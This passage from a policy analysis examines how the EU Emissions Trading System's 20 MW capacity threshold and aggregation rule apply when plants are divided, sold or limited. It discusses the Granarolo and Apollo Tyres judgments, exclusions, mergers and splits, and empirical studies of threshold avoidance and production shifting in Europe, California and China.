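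The European Commission considered lowering the 20 MW threshold to include more small plants, but rejected this in July 2026 as disproportionate because a second trading system, ETS2, will cover most of the emissions concerned (*Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). ETS2 will apply to fuel burned in buildings, road transport and small industry, and should be fully operational in 2028.

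ETS2 also makes the 3 MW exclusion less important. Fuel suppliers, not boiler owners, will have to surrender the allowances, so nobody needs to add up the boilers. A factory that stays out of the EU ETS with ten small boilers will probably still pay for carbon through its gas bill. Its owner will gain from dividing the plant only if the carbon charge in the gas bill is less than the cost of buying allowances and holding a permit under the EU ETS.

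## When part of the site is run by another company

An owner can also divide a plant by selling part of it, without replacing any equipment. Suppose a factory owner with two 12 MW boilers sells one to an energy firm and then buys its steam. The same fuel burns in the same place, but two companies now run 12 MW each. Whether officials may still add the two capacities together depends on who the operator is and whether the boilers are still one installation.

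### Who the operator is

Article 3(f) of the ETS Directive defines the operator as whoever operates or controls the installation or, if national law provides for it, a person who holds decisive economic power over its technical functioning.

The definition does not mention ownership. Under the Commission's guidance on which installations the EU ETS covers, an installation has one operator, and the authority identifies it by who is in control. Suppose a company owns one 12 MW boiler and leases another from a bank, and its engineers run both. The bank does not control when its boiler burns fuel, so the company operates both boilers and its total capacity is 24 MW. A company therefore cannot reduce its total by selling a boiler to a bank and leasing it back.

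Control is a sensible test because, under Article 6, the authority issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the operator can monitor and report the emissions. The bank could do this only by sending someone to read the factory's gas meter.

The test is harder to apply when a factory hires a contractor to staff its boiler house but decides how much steam to make. The contractor operates the boilers in the everyday sense, while the factory controls them, and Article 3(f) does not specify which matters more. The factory is probably the better choice of operator, since it determines how much fuel the boilers burn.

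Article 6 also allows one permit to cover several installations on the same site if they have the same operator. Two units that share a permit are therefore not necessarily one installation.

### The aggregation clause of 2003 and its replacement

Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) originally had only two introductory clauses. One excluded research and testing, and the other, the aggregation rule, required officials to add up activities of the same kind if one operator carried them out "in the same installation or on the same site". The EU rewrote the annex in 2009, with effect from 2013, and added the separate clause on thermal input and the 3 MW exclusion.

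The newer aggregation clauses do not refer to the operator or the site. Officials add up capacities only within an installation. The table shows the effect on a site with two 12 MW boiler houses.

| Situation | 2003 wording | Wording since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| One installation with one operator | 24 MW | 24 MW |
| Two installations with the same operator | 24 MW | 12 MW each |
| Two installations with different operators | 12 MW each | 12 MW each |

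The change matters when one company runs two installations on the same site. Under the 2003 wording, officials added the company's boiler houses together even if it persuaded them that the two were technically separate. Since 2013, persuading them of this has been enough to take both out of the system. The newer wording is simpler to apply, but it makes the installation's boundary much more important, and authorities in different countries draw that boundary differently.

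Removing the words "one operator" had less effect. Read alone, the newer clauses would let officials add together units run by different companies in the same installation. But if an installation can have only one operator, this should rarely happen. Selling a unit to an outside company could also defeat the 2003 rule, which added together only a single operator's activities.

### The dairy and its cogeneration unit

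The CJEU's judgment of 29 April 2021 in *Granarolo* (C-617/19) concerned the sale of a unit. The University of Copenhagen's *EU-Domstolens dom af 29. april 2021, 5. afd., sag C-617/19, Granarolo* (2021) reproduces the judgment in Danish.

Granarolo, an Italian dairy company, has a factory in Pasturago di Vernate with a heat plant of more than 20 MW that supplies heat for processing. The company held an emissions permit for this plant, which also came under an Italian scheme for monitoring small emitters.

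In 2013 Granarolo built a cogeneration unit, which produces electricity and heat from the same fuel, on the factory's site. The unit's thermal input was below 20 MW. The committee that runs the EU ETS in Italy then updated the company's permit.

Granarolo sold the unit in 2017 to E.ON Connecting Energies Italia, a specialised energy company. E.ON received the licences and documents it needed to run the unit, along with rights over the land. In return for agreed prices, it undertook to supply the factory with energy for 12 years. The questions that the Italian court referred, set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Quinta Sezione)* (2021), the Italian text of the judgment, list several other terms:

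- E.ON needed Granarolo's approval for any works on the unit.
- E.ON had to deliver a minimum amount of energy or pay compensation.
- Granarolo would get a discount on the energy after ten and a half years.
- Granarolo could buy the unit back at any time.

After the sale, Granarolo asked the committee to remove the unit's emissions from its permit. The committee refused in June 2018. With E.ON's support, Granarolo challenged the refusal in the regional administrative court for Lazio, which asked the CJEU for a ruling.

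The judgment does not give the unit's exact capacity, but a 15 MW gas-fired unit that runs at full load for 5,000 hours a year emits about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Allowances for that amount would cost about €1.1 million at the average 2025 price. If the unit counts separately after the sale, the buyer does not need these allowances and can pass some of the saving back to the seller through a lower energy price.

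### Italy's objection

The Italian authorities argued that the sale had not changed the plant. In their view, the cogeneration unit still had a technical connection to the factory and could still affect total emissions, so the two formed one installation and needed a single permit. They also argued that it did not matter who ran a unit inside that installation, because officials must define an installation before they can identify its operator.

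They also argued that the supply contract left Granarolo with decisive economic power over the unit, which made it the operator in any case.

The authorities' third argument was that the aggregation rule exists to prevent emission sources from being divided so much that most small and medium-sized plants could fall outside the EU ETS. If the cogeneration unit were counted separately, it would not need a permit, and Granarolo would need fewer allowances. Because the contract put Granarolo in a strong position relative to E.ON, the authorities considered that treating the plant as two installations would circumvent the rules.

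Granarolo replied that the factory and the unit were independent in structure and function, and that they were not one installation just because the unit supplied the factory with energy. E.ON could sell electricity to the public grid, so the unit would not necessarily emit less if the dairy bought less energy from it. Granarolo also pointed out that the aggregation rule applies only to units within the same installation.

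Italy's argument from purpose has some force. The unit could emit just as much after the sale as before, and a competing dairy that kept an identical unit might still have to pay for its emissions. That is hard to reconcile with equal treatment, the Commission's own reason for adding units together. But the text of the rule supports Granarolo, because it requires officials to add up the units of an installation without specifying which units belong to it.

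### Why supplying energy was not enough

The Court first considered the boundary of the installation. The conditions in Article 3(e) concern physical facts, so a contract does not determine whether units are technically connected. A company therefore cannot separate connected units merely by signing a contract, and an authority cannot combine separate units because of a close commercial relationship.

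The Court then identified burning fuel in the heat plant as the Annex I activity to which the cogeneration unit had to be connected. Making dairy products is not listed in Annex I. The unit could therefore belong to the installation only if it was directly associated with the heat plant, and serving the dairy in general was not enough.

The unit clearly met one of the three conditions, since it emitted greenhouse gases. Direct association was more doubtful. The Court held that this required the unit to operate for the purpose of burning fuel in the heat plant. At the hearing, Granarolo and the Commission both said that the unit served only food production. If so, there was no direct association, and the Court left the Lazio court to check whether that was the case.

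A technical connection must contribute to the integrity of the listed activity's overall technical process. The Court held that an energy supply does not meet this test by itself, because almost every industrial activity has one. It can count only if it is built into the process in a specific and special way. The judgment gives no example, but a plausible one is a gas turbine whose hot exhaust replaces the fresh air in a boiler's burners.

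According to the case file, the factory and its heat plant could keep running if the cogeneration unit broke down or closed. The Court concluded that the unit and the heat plant were not one installation, again subject to the Lazio court's checks.

This reasoning makes it easier to separate units in a factory that has a backup. Most factories are connected to the public grid and can keep running if their own generator stops. Heat is harder to replace, but Granarolo had its heat plant. Owners often want a backup anyway, so keeping one may add little cost.

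The outcome might also be different in an industry that Annex I lists by name. In a large paper mill, the listed activity is making paper, so a cogeneration unit that supplies the paper machines serves that activity directly. The authority would still have to show more than an ordinary energy supply for the unit to count as technically connected, since the mill would usually prefer to leave the unit out.

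Ordinary boilers pose a more serious difficulty. Two 12 MW boilers that heat the same factory do not exist to help each other burn fuel, and each can usually run when the other stops. If they failed the Court's test for that reason, they would be two installations, and officials would rarely have anything to add up. It makes more sense to treat boilers with shared pipes and controls as together forming the "stationary technical unit" at the centre of the definition. The test for associated activities would then apply only to equipment outside that unit. But the Court treated Granarolo's cogeneration unit only as a possible associated activity and did not explain where the central unit ends.

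The ruling may even mean that the sale was unnecessary, though the Court did not discuss this. If contracts cannot affect the boundary and the equipment stayed the same, the cogeneration unit was presumably a separate installation while Granarolo still owned it. Under the wording in force since 2013, officials would then have had no reason to add its capacity to the heat plant's. The 2003 wording would have required them to do so until the sale, because one operator ran both on the same site.

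### Who controlled the unit

The terms of the contract do matter for identifying the operator. The Court asked whether Granarolo had lost control over the running of the unit, and therefore over its emissions. It considered the terms as follows:

| Term | The Court's assessment |
|---|---|
| E.ON owned the unit and had the documents needed to run it | Evidence that Granarolo had given up control |
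| E.ON could increase production and sell electricity to the public grid | Evidence that E.ON controlled output |
| E.ON could reduce production, but had to pay compensation if it delivered less than the minimum | The payment did not give Granarolo decisive economic power |
| Granarolo had to approve works and could buy the unit back | Neither right directly gave it control over the running of the unit |
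| The contract fixed the price of energy | This did not let Granarolo determine the unit's emissions |

The Court concluded that Granarolo was no longer the operator and was entitled to an updated permit, provided the Lazio court confirmed the facts. In its summary of the case, the University of Copenhagen emphasizes the transfer of ownership and Granarolo's inability to increase the unit's output under the contract. Ownership is therefore useful evidence of control, but it does not decide the question alone.

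The compensation clause protected Granarolo financially but left E.ON with a real choice about whether to produce. If E.ON did not deliver, it had to pay only the difference between the market price of energy and the contract price. Suppose the contract price is €80 per megawatt-hour and the market price is €100. If E.ON delivers, it receives €80 and bears the cost of production. If it does not, it pays €20. Not producing is better for E.ON only if production would cost more than €100, which is also when an independent power station selling at the market price would stop.

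This works better for electricity than for heat. E.ON can send surplus electricity to the grid, but it can send surplus heat elsewhere only if there is another customer nearby. The dairy's demand could therefore still influence how E.ON runs the unit, but the Court did not treat this kind of influence as control.

Granarolo's right to approve works matters more over the long term. Granarolo could, for example, limit the unit's emissions for years by refusing to let E.ON install a larger engine. But this right would not help it measure emissions or decide how much fuel to burn on a given day. The Court's narrower idea of control fits the operator's duty to monitor and report emissions, although it lets a seller keep considerable influence over the unit.

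### Circumvention and abuse

The Court rejected Italy's argument that updating the permit would circumvent the aggregation rule. The rule is used to decide whether the activities in an installation exceed a threshold, and the heat plant and cogeneration unit were separate installations. The rule is also not a test of who the operator is, so Italy could not use it to make Granarolo responsible for emissions that the company no longer controlled and could not monitor.

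The Court added that the heat plant would remain in the EU ETS because its own capacity was above 20 MW. Granarolo still needed a permit for the heat plant, and only the sold unit's emissions would be removed from it. The sold unit was below the threshold when counted alone.

EU law also has a general principle that people cannot obtain its advantages through fraud or abuse of rights. In particular, the principle prohibits purely artificial arrangements that have no economic reality and whose only aim is an undue advantage. The Court took this formulation by analogy from KrakVet (C-276/18), a case about value-added tax.

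It found nothing in the file to suggest such an arrangement, and no reason to doubt that E.ON ran a genuine, independent business. In its question, the Lazio court had described a real transfer made for efficiency.

The principle offers only limited protection against threshold splitting. A sale that brings in an experienced energy company and also saves the cost of allowances has a commercial purpose, so it is not purely artificial. An authority would have a better case against a shell company that had no staff and took instructions from the factory. But the factory would then probably still control the unit, so the authority could treat the factory as the operator without proving a motive.

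### What the ruling leaves of the aggregation rule

An owner cannot avoid the aggregation rule within one installation by leasing a boiler, putting it in someone else's name or describing it as separate in a contract. But the rule does not apply across installations, and a technically separable unit can fall outside it if the owner really transfers the unit to an independent company.

The Court's answer applies only if the units are not one installation and the seller no longer operates the unit it sold. The Court did not decide what happens if a unit is an essential part of an installation but another company really controls it. Suppose EPZ had sold its coal store to a logistics firm that ran it independently. The power station would still need the coal, so the store would still meet the technical conditions for belonging to the installation. But the installation can have only one operator,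 so the authority would have to either make EPZ responsible for a store it did not run or treat a single technical process as two installations.

The Court also did not have to consider a sale that takes a whole factory below the 20 MW threshold, because Granarolo's heat plant exceeded 20 MW by itself. A factory with a 12 MW heat plant and a 12 MW cogeneration unit could leave the system entirely by selling either one. The sale would probably succeed, because the Court's main reason, that the units are separate installations, does not depend on the size of the heat plant. An authority could still argue that the case is different, because the Court's answer refers to a factory whose heat plant is covered by Annex I.

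It is also unclear how the rules treat sales within a corporate group. Nothing in the judgment suggests that E.ON and Granarolo belonged to the same group, and Article 3(f) contains no rule on affiliates, unlike the revenue test in California's SB 53. If a factory transferred its boiler to a subsidiary with its own engineers and budget, the authority would have to show that the parent operated or controlled the boiler. The parent's ownership of all the shares would be relevant, but the authority would have a much stronger case if the parent's production manager decided each day how much steam the subsidiary should make.

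## When capacity is cut, held in reserve or changed later

An owner may also keep every boiler but claim that the plant's capacity is smaller than it appears, because one boiler is only a backup or because none of them can run at full power. Officials must then decide whether to add up the capacities marked on the boilers or use the amount of fuel the plant can actually burn. A similar question arises when a plant that already has a permit shrinks, is divided or turns out to emit very little.

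### Backup boilers and alternating kilns

Under the Commission's guidance on which installations the EU ETS covers, officials normally count a backup unit in full. A brewery with a 14 MW boiler and an identical spare counts as having 28 MW and needs a permit, even if the spare runs only when engineers service the main boiler. The same applies to two kilns that a factory fires in turn.

The guidance makes an exception if a physical or legal limit prevents the units from running at the same time, in which case only the larger capacity counts. The authority must have set out the limit in an enforceable decision and must inspect it regularly. For example, if a single gas valve can feed either a 14 MW kiln or an 11 MW kiln but never both, the total is 14 MW rather than 25 MW.

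A manager's promise to use one kiln at a time is not enough, however long the factory has kept to it. The factory could still fire both kilns when a large order came in, and the authority might learn of it only afterwards.

### The three boilers at Apollo Tyres

The CJEU considered limits of this kind in *Apollo Tyres* (C-575/20), which it decided on 16 December 2021. MRF (2021) reproduces the judgment in Danish.

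Apollo Tyres uses three steam boilers to make tyres in Hungary. Each boiler has a maximum thermal input of more than 12 MW, but software limited them to 8.991, 8.791 and 8.962 MW. The company had also installed a mechanism that let only two run at once. It calculated its capacity by adding the two highest limits, which gave 17.953 MW.

The company needed both limits to stay below the threshold:

| Limits taken into account | Total capacity |
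|---|---|
| None | more than 36 MW |
| Only two boilers can run at once | more than 24 MW |
| Software settings | 26.744 MW |
| Both | 17.953 MW |

Apollo Tyres had plenty of evidence. The boiler manufacturers' sole representative had certified the software settings, and the company kept daily boiler logs and gas consumption records. Its operating permit, which the authorities had amended for air quality purposes, also showed that two boilers could run together at 17.953 MW.

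The Hungarian minister for innovation nevertheless added up the three boilers' capacities without applying the limits. In March 2020 he fined the company 29 million forints, about €81,200, for emitting greenhouse gases without a permit. Apollo Tyres challenged the fine in a Budapest court, which asked the CJEU whether the calculation under clause 3 of Annex I must account for such a limit.

### Why officials start from the maximum

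The CJEU held that officials must in principle add up the maximum rated thermal inputs of all the units, even if the units run below full capacity. Several language versions of clause 3 use "nominal", which in a technical context usually means the performance stated by the manufacturer or the highest output the equipment can sustain under normal conditions, and neither figure changes when a boiler is run below capacity.

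The Court argued that, in practice, the authority would struggle to enforce the rules if operators could move plants in and out of the system by temporarily burning more or less fuel.

The Court found further support in Article 27a of the Directive, which lets countries exclude backup units that rarely run. This suggests that an idle unit does not automatically drop out of the calculation.

The Court also argued that counting full capacity serves the Directive's aim of reducing emissions cost-effectively, because it brings more plants into the system. This is its weakest argument, because a few paragraphs later the Court relied on the same aim to conclude that officials must not ignore a permanent and verifiable limit.

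### What makes a limit permanent

An operator can therefore have a lower figure accepted only if the limit is permanent and the competent authority can verify both the limit and its permanence. A limit is permanent if nobody can undo it without either major technical work or the authority's permission. The operator must supply the evidence. If a complete shutdown of a unit meets these conditions, officials leave that unit out of the sum.

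Removing half of a boiler's burners and sealing the openings would probably count as permanent, because reversing it would take substantial work. A software setting is more doubtful, since a technician with the right password might change it in minutes, but it could still qualify if changing it required the authority's permission. The test would then depend less on how hard the limit is to reverse physically, and it might also suit a cap on an AI developer's computation.

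The CJEU left the Budapest court to apply the conditions to Apollo Tyres. The air quality permit helped the company's case, but it may not have been enough, because the judgment refers to permission from the authority responsible for emission allowances. A different body might be able to change an air quality permit without consulting that authority.

Another weakness of the company's logs was that they could show only that one boiler had always been off, whereas the test concerns what the plant is able to do. The mechanism that blocked the third boiler was better evidence, provided that nobody could easily disable it.

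Gas records are more useful for checking that a limit still works, if they are detailed enough. A capacity of 17.953 MW corresponds to roughly 1,800 cubic metres of natural gas an hour, so a higher hourly reading would show that the plant had exceeded its limit. A monthly total might not, because a factory could exceed the limit by running all three boilers during the day, then turn them down at night.

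The Court's conditions are slightly looser than those in the Commission's guidance. The guidance requires an enforceable decision by the authority even for a physical limit, whereas the Court accepts a limit that would take major work to undo, as long as the authority can verify it. An operator would still be wise to get a written decision before relying on the lower figure. MRF points out in a commentary that Apollo Tyres would have faced the system's strict penalties, without having received free allowances, if its full capacity had counted. The penalty is €100 for each tonne without an allowance, so a plant that emitted 10,000 tonnes a year would owe €1 million for each year it mistakenly surrendered no allowances.

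According to the commentary, the ruling is also likely to apply to other Annex I thresholds that depend on technical capacity. A glassworks that had permanently blocked off part of a furnace could then argue that its capacity had fallen below 20 tonnes a day.

### When a plant crosses the threshold later

Article 7 of the Directive requires an operator to tell the authority about planned changes to an installation's nature or functioning, and about any extension or significant reduction of its capacity, if they may affect the permit. The authority then updates the permit where necessary. According to the CJEU in *Apollo Tyres*, an operator whose combustion capacity has fallen below 20 MW must be able to argue that it no longer needs a permit.

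The duty works less well for a plant that enters the system by expanding. A factory with 18 MW of boilers has no emissions permit to update, so the authority may not be watching it. If the factory adds a 4 MW boiler, its total rises to 22 MW, and Article 4 bars it from operating without a permit. Unless the authority learns of the new boiler another way, such as through a pollution permit, it depends on the owner to realise that the factory now needs an emissions permit and apply for one.

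Since 2023, Article 2(1) of the Directive has let some operators keep an installation in the system after its capacity falls below the threshold (EU consolidated text, March 2024). The installation must have been included because its combustion units exceeded 20 MW, and the operator must have brought it below that threshold by changing its production processes to reduce emissions. The operator can choose to keep it in until the end of the current five-year period or the end of the next one.

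If a factory has two 15 MW gas boilers and replaces one with an electric boiler in 2027, its counted capacity falls from 30 MW to 15 MW. The country must then let the operator choose whether to leave the EU ETS, stay until the end of 2030, or stay until the end of 2035.

An operator might want to stay because of free allowances. The EU bases them largely on benchmarks, which reflect the emissions of efficient plants, so a factory that has cut its emissions may have allowances left over to sell. Without the option to stay, it could lose this income because of those cuts.

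The option does not seem to cover every way of falling below 20 MW. An owner who sells a boiler, or replaces a large one with several that are too small to count, has not changed a production process to reduce emissions. That owner may still be able to leave the ETS but has no right under Article 2(1) to stay in it.

### Mergers and splits

An installation can also split in two or merge with another while it remains in the system. The authority must then work out how many free allowances each resulting installation should receive, because the number depends partly on past production.

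The European Commission's guidance on mergers and splits takes its definitions from the EU's 2019 rules on free allocation. In a merger, two or more installations that already hold permits, are technically connected and are on the same site become one installation with one permit. In a split, one installation becomes two or more, each with its own permit and a different operator. Selling part of an installation to another existing installation is neither a merger nor a split, and the authority treats it under the rules on changes in production.

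In one of the Commission's examples, installation A has been running since before 2014 and splits into B and C in 2022. The two operators each send the authority:

- contact details and a description of the new boundaries;
- production and emissions data for 2014 to 2018, recalculated as if the split had already happened in 2014;
- a plan that explains how they divided the old data and how they will monitor the new installation;
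- a verifier's report on the data.

The data and free allowances for B and C must add up to those for A, so the operators cannot obtain more free allowances by dividing the historical data in a convenient way. If A made a single product and was entitled to 30,000 free allowances a year, and the equipment that went to B accounted for 60% of past production, B would receive 18,000 and C 12,000. The Commission reviews the result, which takes effect in the first full calendar year after the split.

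The rules also address splits within a corporate group, which Article 3(f) does not mention. The authority must assess these splits, and the Commission tells it to examine the group's structure and make sure that the new installations will not have the same operator. A company therefore should not be able to split an installation just by renaming one boiler house. But the Commission does not say that two subsidiaries of one parent always count as the same operator, so a split may be acceptable if a subsidiary really runs its own plant.

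These safeguards protect the total number of free allowances, not total capacity. Under the rules, a change counts as a split only if each part has a permit afterwards. If a 24 MW plant became two separate 12 MW installations that needed no permits, the change would not count as a split, and the rules on splits would not require the authority to add the two capacities together.

### Exclusions for plants that emit little

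A plant that exceeds 20 MW may still be able to leave the system if it emits very little or if some of its units hardly ever run. Articles 27 and 27a let countries make three kinds of exclusion:

| What a country may exclude | Limit in each of the preceding three years | Other measures to cut emissions required? |
|---|---|---|
| Small installations (Article 27) | Less than 25,000 tonnes, and a thermal input below 35 MW if they burn fuel | Yes |
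| Very small emitters (Article 27a) | Less than 2,500 tonnes | No |
| Backup units (Article 27a) | No more than 300 hours of operation | No |

The tonnages leave out emissions from biomass. Hospitals can also qualify under Article 27 if they take equivalent measures, whatever their size.

Each country decides whether to offer these exclusions, so an operator has no right to one. The country must notify the Commission of each installation it wants to exclude by the time it submits its list for the next five-year period. Under Article 27, it must also consult the operator and show that other measures, such as a national carbon tax, will reduce emissions as much as the EU ETS would. The Commission then has a limited time to object.

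Unlike the entry test, the exclusions depend mainly on how a plant has actually operated. This information is easier to obtain for a plant already in the system, because it has been reporting its emissions. A 25 MW gas boiler at full load emits about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, so it would emit 2,500 tonnes in 500 hours and 25,000 tonnes in 5,000 hours.

An installation needs three years below the limit to qualify to leave the ETS, but a single year at or above it brings the installation back. An installation that returns under Article 27 must stay for the rest of the five-year period. This requirement keeps its status stable, which was also the CJEU's concern in *Apollo Tyres*.

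The exclusion for backup units applies after the capacities are added up. The Hungarian rules quoted in the judgment expressly count backup units in the sum even if they are excluded. In Hungary, a factory with a 15 MW boiler and a 10 MW backup would therefore still have 25 MW, and the main boiler would stay in the system even if the backup did not. The exclusion would save the factory little, since a 10 MW gas boiler that runs for 300 hours emits at most about 600 tonnes.

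The exclusions correct the capacity test in only one direction. A country can exclude a 25 MW boiler that emits 5,000 tonnes a year, but neither article brings in a 19 MW boiler that emits 30,000 tonnes. The emission limits also apply to each installation separately, which gives operators another reason to divide a plant. A 60 MW plant that emits 40,000 tonnes is too large for Article 27. If it became two genuinely separate installations, each with 30 MW and 20,000 tonnes, both could qualify. The operators would gain less than if they left the system entirely, because the country would still have to apply equivalent measures to them.

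## What firms do when a rule stops at a size or company boundary

An owner near the 20 MW threshold can stay out of the EU ETS by buying small boilers, selling a unit or permanently limiting one. No published study seems to measure how often owners do this. Economists have studied the system closely, but mainly to learn how far it reduces emissions, so their evidence on threshold splitting is indirect. Evidence from China and California is stronger on a related response, in which a company moves production to a plant or affiliate that the rule does not cover.

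### Looking for plants just below 20 MW

The European Commission said in slides on possible changes to the aggregation clause that the clause is meant to prevent "building below the threshold". It also raised the option of adding up only units above 3, 5 or 10 MW, and the EU settled on 3 MW. With a limit of 10 MW, an owner could have run any number of 9 MW boilers without a permit for burning fuel.

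Economists often detect avoidance by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose a country would normally have about ten plants in each 1 MW band between 15 and 25 MW. If it had 18 plants in the 19–20 MW band and only two in the 20–21 MW band, some owners probably chose their capacity to avoid needing a permit.

Researchers cannot easily make this count because the capacities are not public. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), a study of French manufacturers, Colmer, Martin and colleagues would have used capacity ratings for a more precise test but knew of no European country that publishes them. Barrows, Calel and colleagues had the same problem in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation When Treated and Control Firms Compete* (2023). They also found no clear level of emissions above which every French plant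 was in the system, so emissions are a poor substitute for capacity.

Even a complete list of capacities would miss some splitting. A plant made up entirely of boilers under 3 MW would appear with a counted capacity of zero, and an owner who sold one of two 12 MW boilers would appear as the owner of a 12 MW plant. Data on individual boilers would be more revealing, because they could show whether the number just under 3 MW rose after the exclusion took effect in 2013.

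Finding no bunching would not prove that the aggregation rule deters owners, because for years many had little to gain from splitting. According to Colmer and colleagues, allowances were almost worthless by the end of 2007 and cost between €8 and €15 for most of the next five years. At €10, allowances for a 24 MW gas plant that ran constantly would have cost about €420,000 a year, compared with €3.1 million at the average 2025 price. Manufacturers also received most of their allowances free, and an owner who received more than the plant needed would have lost money by leaving the system.

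Records of plants leaving the EU ETS may also provide evidence of avoidance. About 35% of installations have left since the system began and a further 16% have stopped operating, according to Carbon Pulse's *More than half of EU's big emitting installations no longer participate* (2024). These figures do not measure avoidance, since a plant may also leave because it has switched to electric boilers or its country has excluded small emitters. Marchioro's *Carbon Permits Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* found that French plants were more likely to exit if they faced a stricter allocation of allowances, but this result is not specific to plants near 20 MW.

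*EU ETS Installation Entries and Exits* (Mazzarano, Raude and Borghesi, 2024) presents a dataset that gives the reason for each entry or exit where it could be identified. A researcher could use it to find plants that left after their capacity fell, and then check whether another company had started running a boiler at the same address. The dataset omits plants whose owners kept them below the threshold from the start, because those plants never entered the system.

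### A threshold that cement producers did respond to

Operators have responded strategically to a different threshold in the EU ETS. From 2013, a plant that produced less than half of its historical output lost half of its free allowances for the following year. A cement works entitled to 700,000 allowances could therefore lose 350,000 by producing just under half of its historical output.

In *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds*, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues used data on individual installations and found that cement producers facing low demand adjusted their output to obtain more free allowances. These firms evidently knew where the threshold was and thought the extra allowances were worth a change in production.

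The study does not show that boiler owners do the same. A cement works can raise its output by running its kiln for a few more weeks, whereas changing a boiler house's capacity takes new equipment or a sale. Training compute is more like cement output, because a developer can track the number of operations during a run and stop just before a threshold.

### Comparing firms inside and outside the system

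Most studies of the EU ETS compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones, before and after the system began. This method, called difference-in-differences, treats any change in the regulated firms that did not also occur in the unregulated ones as an effect of the system.

Colmer and colleagues explain why the system can regulate one firm but not a similar one. Suppose two firms each have two plants and a total capacity of 30 MW. The first has plants of 25 MW and 5 MW, so the system covers its larger plant. The second has two 15 MW plants, and the system covers neither. Comparing the firms is fair if the second had ordinary reasons for building two medium-sized plants. But if it split its capacity to avoid the system, cutting emissions might have been unusually expensive for it, which would make it a poor guide to what the first firm would have done without regulation.

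Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, assume that firms could not choose their status because an installation's size is hard to change. The assumption is reasonable for plants that already existed when the system started in 2005, but less convincing for newer plants and for those whose owners limit their capacity, as Apollo Tyres did.

The studies also differ in how they treat a firm that has some plants in the system and others outside it:

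| Study | Sample | Estimated effect on emissions | Treatment of shifting within a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colmer and colleagues | French manufacturers, 1996–2012; 149 regulated firms, each matched with an unregulated one | −14% in 2005–2007, −16% in 2008–2012 | Counts all of a firm's plants together, so shifts cancel out |
| Barrows and colleagues | French manufacturers, effects for 2005–2015; 255 matched regulated firms | −5% to −25% at regulated plants, depending on the year | Estimates the effect on the firm's unregulated plants separately |
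| Bogachev and Venmans | 1,973 installations in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, 2003–2023 | −12% in 2008–2012, −18% in 2013–2020, −41% in 2021–2023 | Leaves out firms with plants both in and outside the system |

Only Bogachev and Venmans cover the recent years of high allowance prices, when owners had the most reason to shift production. They find a large effect for 2021–2023, but they leave out the firms that could most easily move work from a regulated plant to an unregulated one, so their result doesn't measure how common such moves were.

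### Tests for outsourcing

A regulated firm can also reduce its own emissions by buying goods or energy that it used to produce. If firms had outsourced their most polluting production steps, their value added (revenue minus the cost of materials) should have fallen, but Colmer and colleagues detected no fall. They also estimated that imports rose by 4.5% in 2008–2012, but the increase was not statistically significant. Even an increase of 18.6%, the top of the uncertainty range, would explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added.

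Colmer and colleagues' test for bought electricity comes closest to the situation in *Granarolo*. If many firms had sold their generators and bought the electricity back, regulated firms would have bought a larger share of their energy as electricity. The researchers found no significant change in that share, and no sign that firms had stopped generating their own power.

This is fairly good evidence against widespread sales of generators in France before 2013. An average over 149 firms could still hide a few such sales. The test also covers only electricity, so it would not detect a factory that sold its boiler and bought back the steam.

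*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) looked at whether regulated firms lost business. According to an OECD summary of an earlier version, *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the study compared emissions at 408 installations in the four countries that Bogachev and Venmans later studied, and finances at 3,067 firms across 31 countries. Emissions fell by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, while revenues rose by about 15% and fixed assets by about 8%.

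Rising revenues make it unlikely that production moved to unregulated competitors on a large scale. They are weak evidence about threshold splitting, because a factory can sell one boiler, buy back the steam and still sell as many goods.

### Moving production within a company

Barrows and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what happened at regulated firms' other plants. They modeled competition between French manufacturers to estimate what each firm would have sold and emitted without the EU ETS. Emissions rose slightly at regulated firms' unregulated plants, but by less than they fell at the regulated ones. They report that studies of US Clean Air Act amendments by Gibson (2019) and Soliman (2020) also found offsetting changes between regulated and unregulated plants of the same firm.

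Barrows and colleagues attribute the French increase to higher sales rather than avoidance. They estimate that the EU ETS raised regulated firms' domestic sales by 6–9%, probably because cleaner equipment also lowered costs, and that this made the firms' other plants busier. The size of the increase is uncertain because the fuel survey covers only about a tenth of plants each year and samples small plants at random.

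Whatever the reason, the additional emissions came from plants outside the system. The EU's aggregation rule usually wouldn't cover those plants because it applies only within one installation. The rule can stop an owner from dividing a boiler house, but the owner can still send more orders to a small factory in another town.

Companies with plants in several countries could also have moved production out of Europe. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, using data on the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014. They found no evidence that the EU ETS had displaced emissions from Europe to the rest of the world. Prices were again mostly low and free allocation was generous during this period, so the result may not hold at today's prices.

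Research on California reached a different conclusion. The state's cap-and-trade system began covering large industrial plants and power stations in 2013, and many of the companies affected also had plants in other states. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, compared plants before and after the change. Companies that had difficulty raising money shifted output and emissions from California to similar plants elsewhere with spare capacity, and their total emissions rose. Companies with easier access to finance neither shifted production nor reduced their total emissions.

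Spare capacity probably made the shift cheap, since a company that already has an underused factory in Nevada does not need to build one. The difference between the two groups suggests that some companies can respond strongly even when the average response does not show it. A broader aggregation rule would not have solved California's problem by itself, because the state could count a company's emissions in Nevada but could not easily make the company pay for them.

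### Unregulated affiliates in China

The closest parallel to a rule that stops at a company boundary is a Chinese energy-saving programme that began in 2006. It set targets for about 1,000 of the country's largest industrial energy users, each of which had used energy equivalent to at least 180,000 tonnes of coal in 2004. Many belonged to conglomerates, groups of companies with a common owner, but the programme applied to individual firms, so a smaller steelmaker in the same conglomerate as a regulated firm had no target.

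Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, used a difference-in-differences design to study regulated firms and their affiliates. The regulated firms responded to the programme by cutting output rather than becoming more energy-efficient. Unregulated firms in the same conglomerate made up, on average, 40% of the lost output.

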